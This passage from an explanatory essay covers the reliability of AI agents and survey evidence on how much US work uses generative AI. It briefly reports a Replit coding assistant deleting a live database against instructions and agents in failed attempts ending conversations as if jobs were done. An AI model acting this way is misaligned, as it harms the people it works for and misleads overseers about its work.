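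Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on Princeton's leaderboard succeeded on 80% of attempts. But its AUC, the ranking measure used for the medical networks, was 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

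### Twenty steps in a row

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long job. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent therefore completes a 20-step job 36% of the time if p is 95%, 82% if p is 99%, and 98% if p is 99.9%.

In practice the steps aren't independent. *LOGIGEN* (2026) warns that a small early mistake can lead to a series of errors from which an agent can't recover. But an agent may also notice a mistake and correct it.

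Checking each step stops a mistake from reaching the next one. Here is what happens to the 20-step job if software checks each step and the agent gets one more try when a check fails:

| | Chance that each step ends up right | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 95% | 36% |
| Checks catch four mistakes in five | 98.8% | 79% |
| Checks catch every mistake | 99.75% | 95% |

Checking only at the end is much less efficient, because the agent has to repeat all 20 steps if the check fails. Even with a perfect final check, three full attempts would produce a correct result only 74% of the time.

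These figures hold only if the second try is independent of the first, but the agent may make the same mistake again, as with repeated readings of a smudged invoice. A check can still stop the job and alert someone. But a check after the step comes too late if the action can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

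The check also has to examine the result, because a failed job often looks finished. In 81% of the almost 80,000 failed attempts that Li and colleagues analysed, the agent had changed something in the records and ended the conversation as if the job were done. The researchers could detect these failures because they knew what the records should contain. A business handling a live request doesn't have that information, but it can check simpler things, such as whether a refund exceeds the price the customer paid.

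### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A network that is less accurate than an expert can still do much of the expert's work if it can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a firm has 1,000 claims to classify. The network is confident about 700 and gets 97% of those right, but only 57% of the other 300. An expert would also get 97% of the 700 right, and 90% of the 300.

| Who decides | Claims for the person | Correct decisions |
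|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0 | 850 |
| Person alone | 1,000 | 949 |
| Network passes on its 300 doubtful claims | 300 | 949 |
| Network passes on 300 claims at random | 300 | 880 |

By passing 30% of the claims to the person, the firm matches the person's accuracy with a network that is right only 85% of the time. The saving in labour is less than 70%, though, because doubtful claims probably take longer. If each takes twice as long as an ordinary one, the person still does 46% of the original work. The firm can choose how many claims to pass on by applying the break-even rule for invoices to each level of confidence.

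The last row of the table shows that without discrimination, when the network's confidence is unrelated to which claims it got wrong, passing on 300 claims adds only 30 correct decisions. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents were close to this on the airline tasks, where ignoring their low-confidence answers improved accuracy no more than ignoring answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most agents' confidence was somewhat useful for identifying wrong answers.

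For now, it may be safer to choose which cases people review by the type of case than by an agent's confidence. Uber, for example, plans to stop checking only the kinds of invoice with a perfect record. An airline could likewise send every question about bereavement refunds to its staff. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that the airline would give such a refund after the trip, and a tribunal ordered the company to pay damages.

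How much consistency matters depends on whether anyone reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. In brainstorming, some inconsistency is even desirable because it produces a wider range of ideas.

### People are inconsistent too

It would be unfair to expect agents to succeed every time if people don't. Li and colleagues measured human consistency when they checked their own test. Two people independently judged whether 120 messages from simulated customers contained important invented facts, and they agreed on 114 (95%). All six disagreements were among the 60 messages that AI models had already flagged as suspicious, so the reviewers agreed on 90% of those and all of the others. Two models that judged the messages separately matched the reviewers' final answers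 on only 77% and 80% of them.

This measures agreement between two people on a simple judgement, not whether one person would complete the same office task 20 times. Nobody repeated the 507 tasks with people, which would be hard to do fairly because a person would remember earlier attempts, while the agents started afresh each time. Twenty different people would be a better comparison. If each had a 97% chance of completing a task, all 20 would succeed only 54% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's 46% (231 of 507 tasks) isn't far below that. Its 58% average and the 147 tasks it never completed are much bigger weaknesses.

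If one clerk misunderstands a refund rule, a colleague may still handle the next customer correctly. Every copy of an AI agent has the same weights and usually the same instructions, so a company that uses the agent everywhere may repeat the mistake with every customer. But once someone notices, a single change to the instructions may correct every copy, which is faster than retraining 20 clerks.

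## How much work is done with neural networks today

Much of the use of neural networks is hard to measure because people don't notice it. The rest is deliberate, and good surveys now measure how many US workers use generative AI, for how long and for which tasks.

### Networks inside other products

A neural network is often one part of a product that people use for something else. Evans wrote in the 2019 essay *The deployment phase of machine learning* that existing companies were absorbing machine learning into their products, "often invisibly". Phone cameras, for example, already depended on it as much as on their image sensors. One manufacturer had mounted a phone's image sensor over a production line so that a network could check each item for a particular defect.

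Search engines, recommendation systems and advertising systems have to pick a few items from a huge number. A network can help by predicting how likely a person is to click on each page, video or advert. The task is well defined, and the predictions are very easy to check because the person soon clicks or doesn't, so every visit supplies more training data. Nobody could do this by hand for each visitor, so the alternative to a network is a simpler program, as it was for predicting loan repayments.

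Speech recognition gives some idea of the scale, since Google built its first TPU to cope with the expected demand for voice search.

When a browser translates a web page, the reader uses neither a translator nor a chatbot, so chatbot records miss the translation. Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026) reports that translators' and interpreters' tasks made up 0.71% of the use of Claude, and that much of this was reviewing and validating translations. This is very weak evidence of how much text neural networks translate, because it covers one profession's tasks on one company's models.

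Surveys miss most of this use too. The main US survey defines generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. This definition excludes networks that rank search results or score mammograms, so a radiologist who relies on one every day could truthfully say they don't use generative AI. It probably includes automatic writing suggestions, but people may not think of those as AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the survey's figures as a lower bound.

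A survey of workers also can't count tasks that no worker does any more. If a company has a network answer half of its phone calls, the staff who answer the other half may correctly say that they never use AI.

### Hours at work

The Real-Time Population Survey has asked Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. About 5,000 people answer each time, drawn from an online panel of about 15 million members. Because the panel isn't a random sample of the population, the researchers recruit respondents to match the population's mix of age, sex, education, income and region, then weight the answers to match a large government survey, including on occupation. In earlier checks, the results agreed closely with government data on things the researchers hadn't matched, such as earnings and working from home.

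Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* publishes the latest results, and Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reported the earlier ones:

| | Workers who use generative AI for work | Share of all work hours spent using it | Time saved, as a share of all work hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 40.7% | – | – |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
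| August 2026 | 40.5% | 5.3% | 2.1% |

Chance alone probably does not explain the fall of 4.7 percentage points between May and August. The four surveys up to May each included about 3,660 employed people. The difference between two random samples of that size would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Weighting makes the estimates less precise, but it would have to double the standard error before chance could plausibly explain the fall.

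A change in who answered the survey could explain some or all of the drop over the summer, so it doesn't show that one user in ten gave up AI. Weighting can correct for age and occupation but not for panel members' interest in technology. The same problem could have exaggerated the rise between November and May. The November and August figures are almost equal, which suggests that the share of workers using AI grew little over those nine months. It has clearly grown since August 2024, when it was 33%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a short summary of Bick and colleagues' paper.

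If users work the same hours as everyone else, the August figures imply that they spend about 13% of their working time using AI (5.3 ÷ 40.5). In a 40-hour week, that is a little over five hours, spent on work that would have taken about two hours longer without it. These are workers' own estimates, though, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

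#### The forecast for 2030

The median expert on the LEAP panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of work hours in 2030. Reaching that share by August 2030 requires growth of about 36% a year starting from 5.3% (5.3 × 1.36⁴ ≈ 18), or about 30% a year starting from the May figure.

Whether the share is growing fast enough to meet the forecast depends on which survey is used. The share was about 4% in late 2024. Measured up to May, it had grown by about 35% a year, slightly faster than needed to meet the forecast. Measured up to August, it had grown by only 17% a year. At that rate, it would be about 10% in August 2030, which is what the median member of the public predicted.

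The experts' forecast of 18% depends on people using AI for much more of their work than they do now. Bick and colleagues found that the average time users spent with AI at work stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026. If users keep spending 13% or 14% of their working hours with it, the share can't exceed 14% even if every worker in the country becomes a user.

Agents make reported hours of AI use harder to interpret. Someone who spends ten minutes instructing an agent, which then works for three hours, might report only ten minutes of use. As people hand over larger jobs, the hours they spend using AI could fall while networks do more of the work.

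### Widespread but shallow

Bick and colleagues also measured use task by task. They used O*NET, a US government database that lists about 2,000 detailed work activities, such as "prepare research reports". Because that is too many to ask anyone about, they first asked for each person's occupation and then showed the ten activities that matter most in it. People selected the ones they do, 4.7 on average, and then the ones that generative AI regularly helps them with. The results combine four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026.

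The researchers call adoption of generative AI "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers use it. For more than 40% of tasks, a similar share of the people who do the task use generative AI for it. But fewer than 3% of tasks have a usage rate above 50%, and none is above 70%. The highest rates are for reading documents to gather technical information (61.3%), preparing research reports (60.7%) and designing integrated computer systems (59.5%).

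Even in the occupations that use AI the most, there is no one task for which nearly everyone uses it. In computer programming, 81.2% of workers use it for something, but different people use it for different parts of the job.

These results understate how far generative AI has spread through information processing, because the list also includes physical tasks such as driving trucks and preparing treatment rooms. But physical work doesn't explain all the low rates, since no respondent used AI to record service or repair activities, which mostly involves entering information into a form. The sample for that task may be small, because the list includes any task with at least 20 responses. If 10% of people used AI for a task, a sample of 20 would contain no users about 12% of the time.

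#### What exposure scores predict

An exposure score estimates whether AI could help with a task, regardless of whether anyone uses it that way. Bick and colleagues compared several of these scores with actual use. The best one explained 53% of the variation in use between occupations, and the best available for tasks explained 44% of the variation between tasks. A 2018 score that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell helped to create explained less than 1% between occupations. It was designed for machine learning in general, years before chatbots could write a usable report.

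A widely used score greatly overestimates how much clerical workers use AI. It predicts a rate of 54% for receptionists and 61% for medical secretaries, but the actual rates are 7.6% and 16.8%. Its largest errors also include an underestimate for special education teachers, whose actual rate is 70.9% against a predicted 38.6%. Bick and colleagues suggest that people with more freedom over how they work find uses for AI that the score doesn't account for.

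The most surprising figure is for construction equipment operators, at 60.7% against a predicted 19.5%, but it may not be reliable. An occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included, and with so few the margin of error would be about 21 points either way. Operators who fill in online surveys may also be more comfortable with computers than other operators.

### Different answers for the same job

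AI companies can measure use more directly, from the records of their own chatbots. In the Anthropic Economic Index and similar projects at OpenAI and Microsoft, a model matches a sample of conversations to O*NET activities. This avoids relying on people's memories and covers far more conversations than a survey could.

Labelling is difficult because the model usually has no information about the user's occupation. Suppose an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse some data. In O*NET this belongs under researching topics in one's area of expertise, but the model may label it as analysing data to identify trends, which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Broad labels like this one end up including work from other occupations. About 15% of ChatGPT use in OpenAI's data was labelled as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of US workers are in occupations for which O*NET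 lists that activity.

A task's share of conversations also mixes three things:

share of conversations ∝ how common the task is × how many of the people doing it use AI × how many conversations each use takes

Suppose 100 people write reports and 20 write software, and half of each group use AI. If a report takes two conversations and a piece of software takes 30, there will be 100 conversations about reports and 300 about software. Counting conversations makes software look three times as important, although the adoption rate is the same and software has a fifth as many users.

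Bick and colleagues found only weak agreement between their survey and the companies' records. The correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) was 0.34 for Anthropic, 0.11 for OpenAI and 0.10 for Microsoft. The companies' records also agreed little with one another, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.38. Timing may explain some of the disagreement with Anthropic, whose data came from a March 2025 release, before any of the surveys. Use of Claude has since become less concentrated in a few tasks. The Decoder reported that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier.

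In its June report on the index, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more of that use is now in long agent sessions. It also surveyed its users and found that 23% were managers, although management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude for tasks other than managing, but misclassified conversations could also produce it.

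#### Customer service representatives

Two clerical occupations show how far the measures can diverge. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) introduced the measure in the table's last row, "observed exposure", which combines what a language model could do in theory with how people actually use Claude. eCommerceNews New Zealand reported the values for these occupations.

| | Customer service representatives | Data entry keyers |
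|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI, from the survey | 30.1% | 26.7% |
| Workers who would be expected to use it, from an exposure score | 61.0% | 56.1% |
| Tasks exposed to AI, based partly on Claude's records | about 70% | about 67% |

The first and last rows can both be right, because one counts people and the other counts tasks. For example, ten representatives might each do the same ten tasks. If three of them use AI for four tasks each, and together they cover seven different tasks, the adoption rate is 30% and the coverage is 70%, but AI helps with only 12 of the 100 combinations of person and task. Some of the coverage may not come from representatives, since a shop owner who asks Claude to answer a complaint is also doing a customer service task.

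The last row is more useful for judging whether networks can do a job's tasks, but a figure closer to the 12% is needed to estimate how much of the work they do now.

#### Simulating the work

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimated exposure by having a language model play the part of a worker, break each task into steps, and estimate how long each step takes and how much time a chatbot would save. In one example, a chatbot would save a programmer 25 of the 45 minutes spent working out the core of an algorithm, and eight of the 25 minutes spent in a review meeting.

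Simulating a task step by step can give a much lower estimate of the time AI could save than the older method of rating the whole task against a list of AI's abilities. For a restaurant host taking and recording reservations, the older method gave a saving of 80% to 100%. The simulation gave at most 25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the restaurant's phone and booking system can't do much of the job. The older estimate is closer to what a well-integrated agent could save, and the simulated one is closer to what the host could save with an ordinary chatbot today.

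By this measure, current models could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6% of occupations, compared with 68.7% by the older method. Wan and colleagues then compared the tasks with Anthropic's records and found little or no use of Claude for 79.4% of the tasks where a model could save that much time.

That gap is probably exaggerated. A task counted as used only if it made up at least 0.0025% of work conversations. If conversations were split evenly among the almost 19,000 tasks, each would get about 0.0053%, so a task from a small occupation could fall below the threshold even if everyone in the occupation used Claude for it. People may also do the task with ChatGPT, which the data doesn't cover. The times come from a model's descriptions of the jobs rather than from workers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The survey doesn't have these weaknesses,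 and it also found that most people don't use AI for most of their tasks.

### Why people use networks less than they could

**Reliability** is the explanation that best fits the earlier sections. When an agent fails more than a third of everyday errands, people will avoid it for work where mistakes are serious or slow to find. Only 7.9% of the workers who check documents for accuracy or compliance use AI for it, compared with a predicted 27.6%. For evaluating patients' conditions, the rate is 4.2%, compared with a predicted 17.9%. But mistakes in legal research are serious too, and half of the people who do it use AI. A lawyer can look up a case that a model cites, which may be quicker than finding the case without one.

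Integration matters most when the necessary information is in a company's own systems. Like the restaurant host, a receptionist gains little from a chatbot that can't access the calendar or answer the phone. Wan and colleagues identified proprietary systems and privacy as the main obstacles to saving more time, apart from the need for someone to be physically present.

Rules on confidential records may explain part of why medical secretaries use AI so little, but not all of it, since receptionists use it even less and many of them work outside medicine. Some of these workers may also use AI little because their most suitable tasks have already been automated. If a company's automatic system handles simple enquiries, its staff get only the ones it couldn't answer.

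Whether people use AI for a task seems to depend a great deal on habit. The task itself explains only 11% of the variation in use. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%, and accounting for the individual raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for most of their work, while others with the same tasks hardly use it. But the individual effect also includes the effect of the employer, since someone whose company bans chatbots will report no use for any task, even if they want to use them.

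Bick and colleagues think that people learn to use AI on one task and then apply it to others. Among current users in similar jobs, those who had started at least six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks. Early users may be more enthusiastic, so the researchers also looked at people whose other tasks were ones that AI commonly helps with. These people were more likely to use AI for a given task and to use it at home. If learning is the reason, people should use AI more as they gain experience. Hours per user have stayed flat, which doesn't fit this explanation well, although new users who are still learning could be pulling the average down.

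### Whether use will spread quickly

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly. On this view, a better model does little for a restaurant host until someone connects it to the bookings, decides who is responsible for its mistakes and changes the host's daily work.

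Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, and they described few layoffs but less hiring. All the companies were Anthropic customers, so the sample probably missed companies that had tried to reorganise and given up.

The speed at which people started using chatbots is good evidence that they will try a neural network quickly, but much weaker evidence that they will soon give it a large share of their work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) write that workers have taken up chatbots faster than any other new technology. According to Harvard University's tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. But companies had to buy a computer for each desk, while workers can open a chatbot on the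 computer already there. The comparison also counts anyone who uses AI for work, however little.

Agents are a better reason to expect fast change. Much of the cost of adopting earlier software came from changing the work to suit the program. An agent that can read a company's files and operate its existing software requires fewer such changes, and it can write some of the missing code that connects the company's programs. If agents become reliable enough, a company could give them a task without redesigning it first.

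Anthropic is an extreme case of what widespread use of neural networks might look like. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. As agents spread through the company, it produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts.

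But Anthropic had also rebuilt its work around AI, and the time needed to read the output became a new limit. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers began to put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently. Agents may make it easier to connect a network to a company's software, but the company still has to decide which of the agents' work someone will check, and running six times as many networks won't help an accounts department much if it can't yet trust one with its invoices.
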